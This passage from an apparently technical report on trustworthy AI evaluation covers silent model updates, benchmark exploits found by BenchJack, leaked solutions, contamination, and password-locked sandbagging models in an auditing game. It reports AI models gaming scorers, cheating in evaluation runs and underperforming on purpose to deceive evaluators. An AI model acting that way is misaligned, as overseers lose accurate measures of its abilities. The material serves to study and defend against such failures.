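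IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that were supposed to serve the same model, which the paper attributes to real differences in precision and low-level software. Detecting these differences helps customers who want identical replies, but it isn't evidence of fraud. A dishonest provider could also easily recognise requests for random numbers, and the paper cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint. Auditors who suspect deliberate cheating should draw most of their prompts from ordinary use.

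### Watching for silent updates

People outside the developer have no reference copy of a closed model, but they can still compare today's service with last month's. The cheapest method uses the log probabilities that some APIs return, which show how likely the model was to produce each candidate token. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the reply's first token. In laboratory tests, the method could detect one step of further training. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it would cost 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

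They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They could not confirm these changes because two companies didn't reply and two others declined to give details. One of the companies that declined, Nebius AI, did say it makes changes regularly. Only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

Their later method, B3IT, needs only the text of the reply. It searches for prompts on which two candidates for the first token are almost exactly tied, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other even at temperature zero. A slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and then only one token appears. Three replies from an unchanged model will all start with the same token a quarter of the time, but the chance of this happening on all of five such prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 percent. Chauvin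 and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including the replacement that Together AI had announced.

These methods detect that something changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. They also can't show that the service was running the tested model in the first place. For a closed model, an evaluator with access to an enclave can solve the second problem by collecting extra replies to ordinary prompts during the attested run and keeping them secret. These replies can then serve as the reference sample, so that later tests compare the public service with the weights that were scored.

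### One set of weights, two systems

Even when users get the model that was tested, the system around it can differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as "two configurations" of one model. Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. According to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to certain approved organisations in the United States.

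If Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 use identical weight files, as Anthropic's description suggests, a hash of the weights would be the same for both. An evaluator who tested Mythos 5.1 on hacking tasks could publish a correct score with a correct hash, and a reader who applied the score to Fable 5.1 would overestimate what the public can get from it. The opposite mistake, underestimating what the weights can do because Fable 5.1 scored low, is more dangerous. The low score may reflect only the safeguards, and somebody who stole the weights or found a way around the filters would have the abilities of Mythos 5.1. Tests of dangerous capabilities should therefore report results both with and without safeguards.

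Statistical tests can miss the difference too. The earlier Fable 5 handed requests over to Opus 4.8 when the safeguards flagged them as risky. A monitor that sends the letter "x" or asks for random digits would probably never trigger the hand-over.

To identify a system, the developer has to expand the commitment it made before the test into a complete list of the system's parts. This adds every other model that may answer, the filters and their thresholds, the routing rules, the tools and the class of user. A hash of this list can replace the weight hash in an attestation if the enclave's software checks every item and all the components run inside attested enclaves. A web search tool remains a weak point because its results change daily even if its code doesn't.

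### When a change requires a new evaluation

Chauvin and colleagues observe that regulators assess a system once and then assume that the API keeps serving the same model. Under a safer rule, a result would apply only to the exact system in the committed list. If any item on the list changed, the result would lapse until the provider supplied the evidence described below.

| Change | Evidence needed before the old result applies again |
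|---|---|
| Another machine with the same hardware, files and settings | A valid attestation from the new machine |
| Serving software, type of chip or numerical precision | Both versions answer the same test questions, and the loss stays within a limit set beforehand |
| Weights, however small the change | A full new evaluation |
| System prompt or sampling settings | All safety tests and a random part of the ability tests |
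| Safety filter or routing rule | Tests of the requests it is meant to affect, and a sample of other requests to look for side effects |
| New tool or wider permissions | Ability and safety tests in which the model can use them |

Some experimental evidence supports the strict treatment of weights. After Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on programming examples, their test could detect a difference in how it continued Wikipedia articles. A developer may therefore honestly but wrongly say that an update affects only one skill.

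Small losses can also add up. If each of ten updates lowers the model's score by one point and the limit is two points, every update passes when the evaluator compares it with the previous version, but the model ends up ten points worse. The evaluator should always compare each update with the last version that went through a full evaluation.

Urgent security fixes need an exception, since users shouldn't have to wait for a benchmark while an attacker exploits a known flaw. The provider can install the fix at once, log it, and mark the score as provisional until the tests are complete.

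The evaluator should decide which row of the table a change belongs to, using criteria that it published before the first test. The developer knows the change best and should have to describe it in the log before it goes live. But the developer also has an incentive to call updates minor, because doing so saves money and avoids delay. If the two disagree, the full evaluation should be the default. Where a law or licence depends on the result, the regulator should set the limits on acceptable loss, because how much extra risk the public should bear is not a technical question for the evaluator to settle alone.

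## What attestation does not show about the test

An attested evaluation establishes that code with a known hash ran a model with a known hash on questions with a known hash, and that this produced a particular output. If Q stands for the questions, M for the model and S for the scoring code, the evidence shows that

S(M(Q)) = R.

Attestation doesn't show that the scoring code marks correctly, that the questions are sound, or that the test measures the ability it is named for. If a bug gives full marks to every reply, the enclave will sign a score of 100 percent, a zero-knowledge proof of the same calculation will be valid, and a second party that repeats the run will also get 100 percent. The hashes help anyone who later looks for the bug, because they identify the exact files to examine.

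### Full marks without solving a task

BenchJack, a tool described in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), looks for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing the tasks. It directs an AI coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, noting wherever the scorer handles something the tested model could have altered. It then searches for known kinds of flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, using only the information and actions available to a model in an ordinary test.

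In May 2026 the team reported results for ten popular benchmarks of programming, web browsing and other computer work. BenchJack found 219 flaws, which fall into eight classes. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploits succeeded on fewer than 90 percent of tasks.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
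| Poor isolation | The model works in the same environment as the scorer and can interfere with it |
| Answers within reach | The model can find the reference solution during the test |
| Outside code in the scorer | The scorer executes material that the model supplied |
| Impressionable AI judge | Text in a reply can sway the model that grades it |
| Weak matching | The scorer looks for words or patterns that a wrong answer can also contain |
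| Gaps in the scoring logic | A model can satisfy the checks without completing the task |
| Misplaced trust | The scorer relies on reports, such as test results, that the model could have changed |
| Excessive permissions | The model has powers that the task doesn't need, such as unrestricted internet access |

Most of the flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, so the total of 219 doesn't show how severe they were. Poor isolation and misplaced trust did the most damage, because one such flaw can compromise every task. An enclave prevents neither, since both are flaws in the software it measures. The pseudocode in *Attestable Audits* has the isolation flaw, because it puts the model and the audit code in one sandbox.

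Repairs worked only on benchmarks with a sound basic design. After one round of fixes, almost all the original exploits failed, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair on these four (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro) cut the share from nearly all tasks to under 10 percent, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench probably need a redesign. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits. Claude Code made both the attacks and the repairs, so another attacker may find exploits it missed.

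The study shows what a model could do, not what models usually do. But Wang, Li and colleagues also cite METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents. METR observed two 2025 models manipulating their scores in over 30 percent of evaluation runs without being instructed to. Flawed scoring can also mislead when nobody attacks it. ddkang reports in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* that ten agent benchmarks misestimated ability by between 1.6 and 100 percent.

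This problem is worst for tests of hacking ability, because the skill under test is also the skill needed to break the test. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, conclude that the test environment must be more secure than the target the model is supposed to attack. They recommend hardware isolation and separate access rights for the model and the answers. They would also plant random values where an honest solver has no reason to look, and distrust the score of any model that repeats one. An evaluator could also pay for an attempt to cheat, and treat the environment as secure enough if an agent with a budget of, say, $10,000 fails to break it. This standard is rough, but a verifier can at least compare the budget with the cost of an ordinary run.

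### Solutions left in the test environment

SWE-bench takes its tasks from open-source projects. The model receives a problem description and the project's code from before the fix, and the scorer runs tests to check the model's repair. If the model's copy of the code still includes the project's later history, the model can look up the fix.

This happened with IQuest-Coder-V1, an open programming model from IQuestLab. The company announced a score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but Wang, Li and colleagues report that roughly a quarter of the correct answers came from the project history. According to the review *IQuest-Coder-V1*, IQuestLab had used an outdated version of the test environment. The company then reran the test in the official version and published a score of 76.2 percent.

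In the first run, the named model produced the answers and the scoring code marked them, so an enclave would have signed the score of 81.4 percent. The attestation would have shown that IQuestLab's environment had a different hash from the official one, but a verifier would still have had to discover that that environment, an old version, leaked solutions.

The model had copied about 100 of its 407 correct answers, yet closing the leak lowered its score by only 26 tasks. Apparently it could solve most of those tasks without copying. The evaluator therefore can't correct such a score by subtracting the copied answers, and has to repeat the run without the leak.

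The same fault turned up in a version of SWE-bench for several programming languages, where the setup code had removed later history from Python projects but not from the others. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares eight models on 300 tasks with and without that history. No model scored higher without it. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0, so the leak could have changed the ranking as well as the scores. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after catching models copying from project histories there too, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

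### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Pro

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, out of 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI picked those 138 because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task.

In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One test, for example, required a function with a particular name, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked features that the description left out. The original fix for one mathematics library solved three problems, but the task described only one of them and the tests checked all three. A further 5.1 percent had other faults.

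The 59.4 percent is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because hard tasks are more likely to be faulty than easy ones. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the 500 if all the others are sound. That is still more than the 5 to 10 percent that appears as an earlier estimate in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The true share could be higher, because a sample of tasks that a model fails will mostly reveal tests that reject correct work. Tests that accept wrong work are more likely to be among the tasks the model passed. (The BenchJack paper describes the audit as having found tests that pass incorrect solutions, which is the reverse of OpenAI's main finding.)

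OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. The next day, an outsider published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, after checking 100 randomly chosen tasks with help from the AI model Claude. Many tests barely checked the requested feature. One task asked for a way to register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task required a wrong answer because the benchmark had copied an old version of the tests, which the project later corrected.

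OpenAI later audited the benchmark. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4 percent of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

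The two main kinds of fault distort a score in opposite directions. Let *s* be the share of tasks whose tests reject every correct answer, *l* the share whose tests accept anything, and *p* the share of sound tasks that a model solves. Its score is

(1 − s − l) × p + l.

With s = 0.2 and l = 0.1, a model that solves 60 percent of the sound tasks scores 52 percent, and one that solves 90 percent scores 73 percent. The faults lower both scores and shrink the difference between the models from 30 points to 21.

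If a share s of tasks reject all correct answers, no model should be able to score above 1 − s. In SWE-bench Pro, the engineers judged overly lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1 percent. If the other broken tasks reject all correct answers, the highest possible score is between 75 and 77 percent. But OpenAI reports a top score of 80.3 percent, up from 23.3 percent eight months earlier. Under this assumption, models must have passed at least 26 tasks that they should have failed. The reviewers may have been too harsh about some of these tasks, or the models may have guessed the unstated details, copied the fix or seen it in training. A verifier could not determine which of these happened from an attested score of 80.3 percent.

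### One model with several genuine scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model got 62.7 percent in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for all companies, and 99.9 percent in a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

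Both scores are genuine. A customer who will use the model with OpenAI's features may care more about the second. Someone comparing companies needs the first, and the foundation treats 62.7 percent as the comparable figure. If an attestation includes the hash of the harness, a verifier can tell the two runs apart, but the attestation doesn't show which run answers a reader's question. The evaluator therefore has to choose the main harness and give the reason before the test.

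How an evaluator counts cheating can matter even more. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though METR did not consider any of them robust.

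Counting cheating runs as failures gives the lowest estimate of what a model can do, and counting them as successes gives the highest. The low estimate is probably too low, since IQuest-Coder-V1 solved most of the tasks it had copied solutions for once it had to do them itself. The high estimate credits the model with work it never did. Fixing the loophole and rerunning those tasks is better than using either rule. If that is impossible, the evaluator should publish the results under each rule, as METR did, and name as the main result the one from the rule it registered beforehand.

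Evaluators can show how the harness affects scores by using more than one. The SWE-bench website has an open ranking for complete programming systems and a separate one in which every model works in the same minimal environment. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) first reproduced the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, using OpenAI's own programming tool, which gave it some assurance that its setup wasn't holding the model back. It also documented its hardware, because slow or overloaded machines can lower scores on programming tests.

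### Whether a test measures what its name says

A test with perfect scoring code and no faulty questions can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) separates the phenomenon a benchmark is about from its task and its metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school math word problems, and the metric is exact match with the right answer. A high score supports a claim about mathematical reasoning only if school problems represent such reasoning well.

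A benchmark's questions often represent only part of the skill it is meant to measure. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so the questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. According to Bean and colleagues, a good score on these benchmarks would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

For their review, the researchers started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, selected those that mentioned benchmarks and language models, and narrowed these down to 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then assessed them:

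- 78.2 percent defined what they were measuring, but almost half of these definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness".
- Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3 percent took all their questions from whatever datasets were readily available, and another 27.0 percent took some that way.
- 53.4 percent gave any evidence that the test measured the intended property.
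- 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These percentages are approximate. Two experts independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The papers date from 2024 or earlier, so they predate many of the agent benchmarks that companies now advertise. The low figure for statistics is still hard to dismiss, because it is easy to check whether a paper reports any uncertainty.

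Tests also measure skills that nobody meant to test. For example, 21.1 percent of the benchmarks required the model to answer in a structured format, which can itself be difficult. Similarly, unreadable replies lowered the Cambridge enclave prototype's multiple-choice score.

Researchers can check a test's validity by comparing scores across benchmarks. Scores on a reasoning test should agree with scores on other reasoning tests (convergent validity) and agree less closely with scores on tests of other abilities, such as vocabulary (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this approach to 56 benchmarks. The comparison needs scores from many models, so it can't validate a new private test that has been run on only one.

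### Errors in the audit of a test

Another way to check a test is to alter its questions. Rewording a question or changing its layout shouldn't affect the answer, while reversing its meaning often should. An auditor can compare the two effects with the ratio

change after reversing the meaning / largest change after rewording or reformatting,

where a value well above 1 suggests that the model responds to the substance. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, published in July, tried this on five safety benchmarks with two small open models, using 200 questions per benchmark. Their own software repeatedly produced plausible numbers for the wrong reasons. They describe five kinds of failure:

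1. Some alterations never reached the model. For two benchmarks, the scoring program built its own prompt and ignored every change to the answer labels, so the model seemed perfectly stable.
2. A program that extracted answers could read only 44 percent of one model's replies and marked the rest wrong. Changes in layout then affected how many replies it could read, which looked like a change in the model.
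3. The scoring did not follow the benchmark's rules. One model got 0.99 on a test of social bias, which looked like excellent fairness. The program had in fact treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so the model had shown almost the greatest possible bias.
4. The error bars were wrong because the software resampled original and altered questions separately instead of keeping each pair together.
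5. The ratio did not suit every benchmark. On a test where changing a person's demographic group should make no difference, a perfectly fair model gets a ratio of zero, and so does a broken test.

Enclaves would have signed all of these results. Li and colleagues propose six checks before anyone relies on such an audit. The alterations must reach the scorer, and any program that extracts answers must read at least 95 percent of the replies. The model's original score must clearly beat guessing. Rewording or reformatting must change the score by at least 0.02, because the ratio divides by this change and is meaningless when it is close to zero. The auditor must group each question with its altered versions when computing error bars. The auditor must also state whether reversing the meaning ought to change the answer. Every software repair must include a test for the bug and an inspection of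 the raw output.

The researchers added the last check because one of the bugs had entered the software while they were fixing another. The check on small denominators was also useful. One model had a ratio of about 85 on one benchmark, mostly because rewording and reformatting had changed its score by only 0.012.

The researchers had not finished implementing the last two of the six checks, so none of the ten pairs of model and benchmark could have passed all six. The fact that none did is therefore not evidence about the five benchmarks. The study covered only two models and was done by one research team, so it can't show how common such failures are, but it does show that they can go unnoticed until somebody reads the raw output. The researchers' most useful proposal is that auditors publish a log of their own errors, including the wrong number each error produced, how they found the error,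 and how much correcting it changed the result.

### Secret questions hide their own faults

Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. The critic on LessWrong could point out faults in SWE-bench Pro within a day because anyone can read its public tasks. The full benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, according to *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026). OpenAI's audit covered only the 731 public tasks, which come from 11 projects, so the estimate of 30 percent may not hold for the other 1,134.

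A private test therefore deserves less initial trust than a public one that many people have examined, even if the private test's scores are harder to fake. The evaluator can earn some of that trust in three ways.

The first is confidential inspection. Experts who have signed a confidentiality agreement can read a random sample of the questions, with their answers and scoring code, and check that the hashes match the evaluator's commitments. Otherwise, the evaluator could show them a better set than the one it uses. AI agents could also inspect every question inside an enclave and release only the number of faults of each kind. The inspecting model would have to run inside the enclave too, since sending the questions to a company's API would reveal them to that company. But agents alone aren't enough. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers identified more than twice as many tasks with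 overly lenient tests as the agent-assisted review did.

Evaluators can also release retired questions, along with the models' replies and the marks. If they use a randomness beacon to choose which questions to retire, the fault rate among the released questions is a fair estimate of the rate among the rest. However, this reveals faults only after people have used the scores.

The third remedy is to publish the test's error rate with its uncertainty. If inspectors read 60 random questions out of 500 and find 18 faulty, the estimate is 30 percent, plus or minus about 11 points. If they find none, the true rate could still be almost 5 percent.

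The inspectors have to check questions the model passed as well as those it failed. Suppose a test of 500 questions contains 25 that reject every correct answer and 25 that accept any answer, and a model solves 60 percent of the other 450. It scores 59 percent. If the developer contests only its failures and gets the 25 overly strict questions removed, its score rises to 62.1 percent. Removing both kinds gives the correct 60 percent. OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that its own model had trouble with, which was reasonable for deciding whether to abandon the benchmark but would have been a biased way to correct a score.

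### What to publish with an attested result

The evaluator should publish the following with the score and the hashes. It can do this without revealing any secret question.

| Disclosure | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| The property the test is meant to measure, what it leaves out, and how the evaluator chose the questions | Whether the score supports the claim that somebody bases on it |
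| Harness version, tools, hardware, and limits on time and answer length, with a second result from a neutral harness where one exists | Whether the score is comparable with others, and how much of it is due to the setup |
| Scoring rule, and the share of replies that the scorer couldn't read | Whether the model failed the questions or only the format |
| Number of runs with detected cheating, and the score under each way of counting them | How far the result depends on that choice |
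| Score of an agent that does nothing, and the outcome and budget of a deliberate attempt to cheat | Whether a model could have got the score without solving the tasks |
| Share of faulty questions in each direction, the size of the sample, how the inspectors chose it and who they were | How far faults could have raised or lowered the score |
| Confidence interval for the score | Whether a difference from another model could be due to chance |
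| Log of errors found in the evaluation, with results before and after each correction | Whether anyone looked at the raw output, and how much the corrections mattered |

The enclave can calculate and sign some of these items, such as the share of unreadable replies and the confidence interval. Others are human judgements, including the purpose of the test and the share of faulty questions. The evaluator can record these judgements in a signed statement in the transparency log before the run, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the score. Later corrections should appear as new entries next to the original. If the evaluator saved the model's replies, a verifier can apply a corrected answer key to them without running the model again. A leak in the environment requires a new run, because the saved replies don't show what the model would have done without the leak.

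## What attestation does not show about the model's effort and preparation

Even with sound questions and a correct scorer, contamination or sandbagging can make a score misleading. Contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in the training data, makes a model look more able than it is, while sandbagging, deliberately failing some questions, makes it look less able. The record of the run is still accurate in both cases, because the enclave loaded the committed weights and those weights produced the signed answers.

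### Looking for test questions in a model

Outsiders rarely see a developer's training data, so they look for traces of the test questions in the model. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked 31 models on GSM8K and MATH, two collections of mathematics problems with separate training and test sets.

One of their measures was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives every actual next token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. If it knows the text by heart, the perplexity is close to 1. They also cut each problem off at five places and checked whether the model continued with exactly the right words. Some texts are simply easy to predict, so they had ChatGPT paraphrase the problems and calculated

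relative drop = (result on original − result on paraphrase) / result on original.

A model that correctly continues 38.47 percent of the original fragments and 21.52 percent of the paraphrased ones succeeds 44 percent less often on the paraphrases, which suggests that it remembers the original wording.

About half of the models appeared to have trained on the practice problems. Trask and colleagues cite this study as strong evidence of leaked benchmark data, but training on practice problems is legitimate if the developer discloses it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The evidence on test questions is weaker. The small model Qwen-1.8B correctly completed every fragment of 223 practice problems from GSM8K, but it did so for only 25 of the 3,000 MATH test questions tried. Even if it would have failed all 25 without the leak, the leak would have raised its score by less than one point.

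However, exact matching misses reformatted questions. The developer of Aquila2-34B accidentally trained it on the entire GSM8K test set, but the model's output failed to match because it kept writing "The answer is" where the official text has a row of symbols. The comparison with paraphrases did flag the Aquila2 models, but Xu and colleagues looked for a difference between practice and test problems, so their method can fail when both have leaked. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) extended leak detection to multiple-choice tests with reordered options. It examined 35 open models and also found a high risk of leakage in the Qwen family.

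### How much a leak raises the score

These methods detect a leak but don't measure how much it raises the score. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by training dozens of small models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch, with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in the training data. With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies.

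The number of copies is hard to extrapolate to a frontier model. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model was trained on 6.9 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. A hundred copies made up about 2 percent of its training data and about a fifth of the smallest model's. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, they would make up 0.0014 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that adding fresh data weakens the effect of a leak, while using a larger model strengthens it. They warn that the thresholds may shift at larger scales.

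The paper also calculates, by extrapolating from five small models, that training on one copy of the test can help a model predict the wording of the official solutions better than infinite computing power would without that copy. Scores hardly moved after one copy, which suggests that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, can reveal a leak too small to affect the score.

Memorised answers are fragile. On problems that had been reworded or given different numbers, contaminated models did no better than clean ones, however many copies they had seen. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of lightly contaminated models roughly in half and those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. With more randomness, a model is more likely to depart from the memorised text, and it may not return to it. If each token has a 99.9 percent chance of being the memorised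 one, the model reproduces a 100-token solution exactly 90 percent of the time, but a 1,000-token solution only 37 percent of the time. An evaluator who suspects memorisation can therefore change the numbers in a sample of questions and rerun the test.

### Training on similar questions

Changing the numbers in test problems doesn't expose a developer who trained on thousands of similar problems with different numbers. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) distinguishes leaks of the test questions from leaks of related material, such as the practice problems. Training on related material can teach a real, if narrow, skill. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained their clean models further on the MATH practice problems, the models became better at predicting the solutions to test problems that weren't in their training data.

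Abdelnabi and colleagues use the word "bench-maxxing" for training a model on a benchmark's format and environment. They suspect, but have not tested, that this raises scores even if the model never sees a question from the test. The Chatbot Arena experiment described earlier, in which training on the site's prompts doubled a model's win rate on a related test, is consistent with this hypothesis.

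Fresh questions solve the problem of exact copies, but they don't help against preparation for the test's format if they keep that format. The score then measures how well the model answers questions of this type, and may overstate how well it does the work they are meant to represent. To check whether it does, the evaluator needs a second test of the same skill in a format the developer has not seen.

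### Leaks that happened before the run

The enclave in the Gemini pilot kept the questions out of Google's future training data, including by accident. An enclave can't remove what a model has already learned, but it can help the evaluator look for earlier leaks. The weights are inside the enclave, so the evaluator's code can measure perplexity on secret questions. The evaluator would write paraphrases beforehand, run the model on both versions and release only the relative drop. Trask and colleagues list token-probability audits among the tests for which evaluators request direct access to the weights.

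A benchmark's author can also plant a unique random string in the published files and later check whether a model can reproduce it, as Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend. This catches careless developers, but a dishonest one will delete the string before training.

A developer could in principle go further by using a system like ZkAudit, described earlier, to prove that a search of its training dataset found none of the test questions. But it would also need to prove that training on this dataset produced the committed weights, which takes much more computation. Without that second proof, the developer could leave any file containing the test questions out of the dataset. The proof would have to cover every stage of training, since a short final round on the test questions might be enough to raise the score.

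Attested training might provide the same evidence with fewer resources. The machines that train the model would run in confidential mode and sign the hashes of the files they load and the weights they produce. The developer would have to do this from the first day, because nobody can create such a record afterwards.

Either method is only as good as its search, and a search loose enough to catch paraphrases would also flag thousands of harmless school problems. Developers also train on text written by other models, which may have memorised the test and may reproduce versions of it. For most evaluations, new questions and a dated commitment to the weights are far cheaper and give better protection. Proofs about training data would be most useful for old public benchmarks, whose questions cannot be replaced without losing the comparison with earlier models.

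### Models that fail on purpose

A developer can train a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, which researchers call password-locking. The developer sends the locked model to the evaluator, while its own staff or chosen customers use the password to get the full ability. The developer's hidden code can also add the password to customers' prompts. Comparing weight hashes will not reveal either arrangement, because the weights are the same with or without the password.

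Sandbagging can also come from the model, if training has given it goals that a high score would endanger. It can happen by accident too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mentions failed attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, which may leave the knowledge in place and only stop the model from showing it.

The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), where Taylor works, ran the study with FAR.AI and Anthropic to test whether evaluators can catch a sandbagging model. A red team prepared five models, two password-locked and three honest. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were. It had the weights, full control of the prompts, and a weaker model it knew to be honest.

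The red team built Cedar from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to imitate the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on many kinds of tasks. Its password was a string of special tokens that never occur in ordinary text. Oak, built from the same 70B model, failed only at hacking exercises. It failed when its tool description was indented by the usual four spaces and worked normally when the description was indented by two. The red team also gave some models odd habits to mislead the blue team.

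In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
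| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models in each phase, and wrongly accused three honest models in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. The researchers admit that the percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded a team for going above 90 percent or staying at or below 50. In an easier practice game, where the honest models had no misleading habits, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and made no false accusations.

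The study covered ten models and one blue team, and Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate general detection rates from it. But it closely matches the case of a dishonest developer, because the red team trained its models specifically to deceive evaluators. It is good evidence that reading transcripts won't reliably expose such a developer. For example, Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model because the red team had trained Cedar on a weaker model's outputs.

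### Training as a way to recover the ability

Fine-tuning, a short additional round of training, worked much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model. This restored Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks, but fine-tuning after the game raised Oak's result on those tasks by about 35 points.

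The honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained ten points on a science test, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Part of such a gain arises because the team ran the same test after each round of training and kept the round with the highest score. This is the same selection effect as reporting the best of 27 runs. An evaluator can avoid it by using one set of questions to choose the round and another to measure the reported score.

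A demonstration can also teach the model the answer. At noughts and crosses, nearly every model reached almost 100 percent after training on a single game, because the opponent always played the same moves and the model could repeat the winning ones. Some of Oak's 35-point gain probably also came from new learning, since its password raised its score by only 13 points.

Proving that somebody hid an ability matters less for a safety decision than recovering the ability, and Taylor and colleagues recommend concentrating on recovery. The evaluator can treat the score after fine-tuning on demonstrations as the model's ability, because a thief or a customer with the weights could do the same training. A developer may fairly object if the demonstrations taught the model something dangerous that it didn't know, so the evaluator should test the model on tasks that the demonstrations don't solve.

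The training has to use the right kind of task. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other subjects did not improve its hacking. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help either. For open-ended work such as research, it may be that nobody can write a perfect demonstration. The evaluator could then let the model try many times and reward its successes, but if the model almost never succeeds, there is nothing to reward. If it lets one attempt in 10,000 succeed, there is a 90 percent chance that 1,000 attempts will include no successes.

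More recent work has looked for faster methods inside the model. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) overwrites a few internal values with those of an honest reference model and recovers about as much ability as fine-tuning does. Its conclusion lists finding such a reference model outside the laboratory as an open problem. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that this approach requires access to the weights, and anyone with that access can fine-tune the model anyway. Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, rated Cedar as deceptive, but double negatives also triggered them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that later research found probes work differently from model to model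 and transfer poorly between kinds of deception.

### Whether models recognise a test

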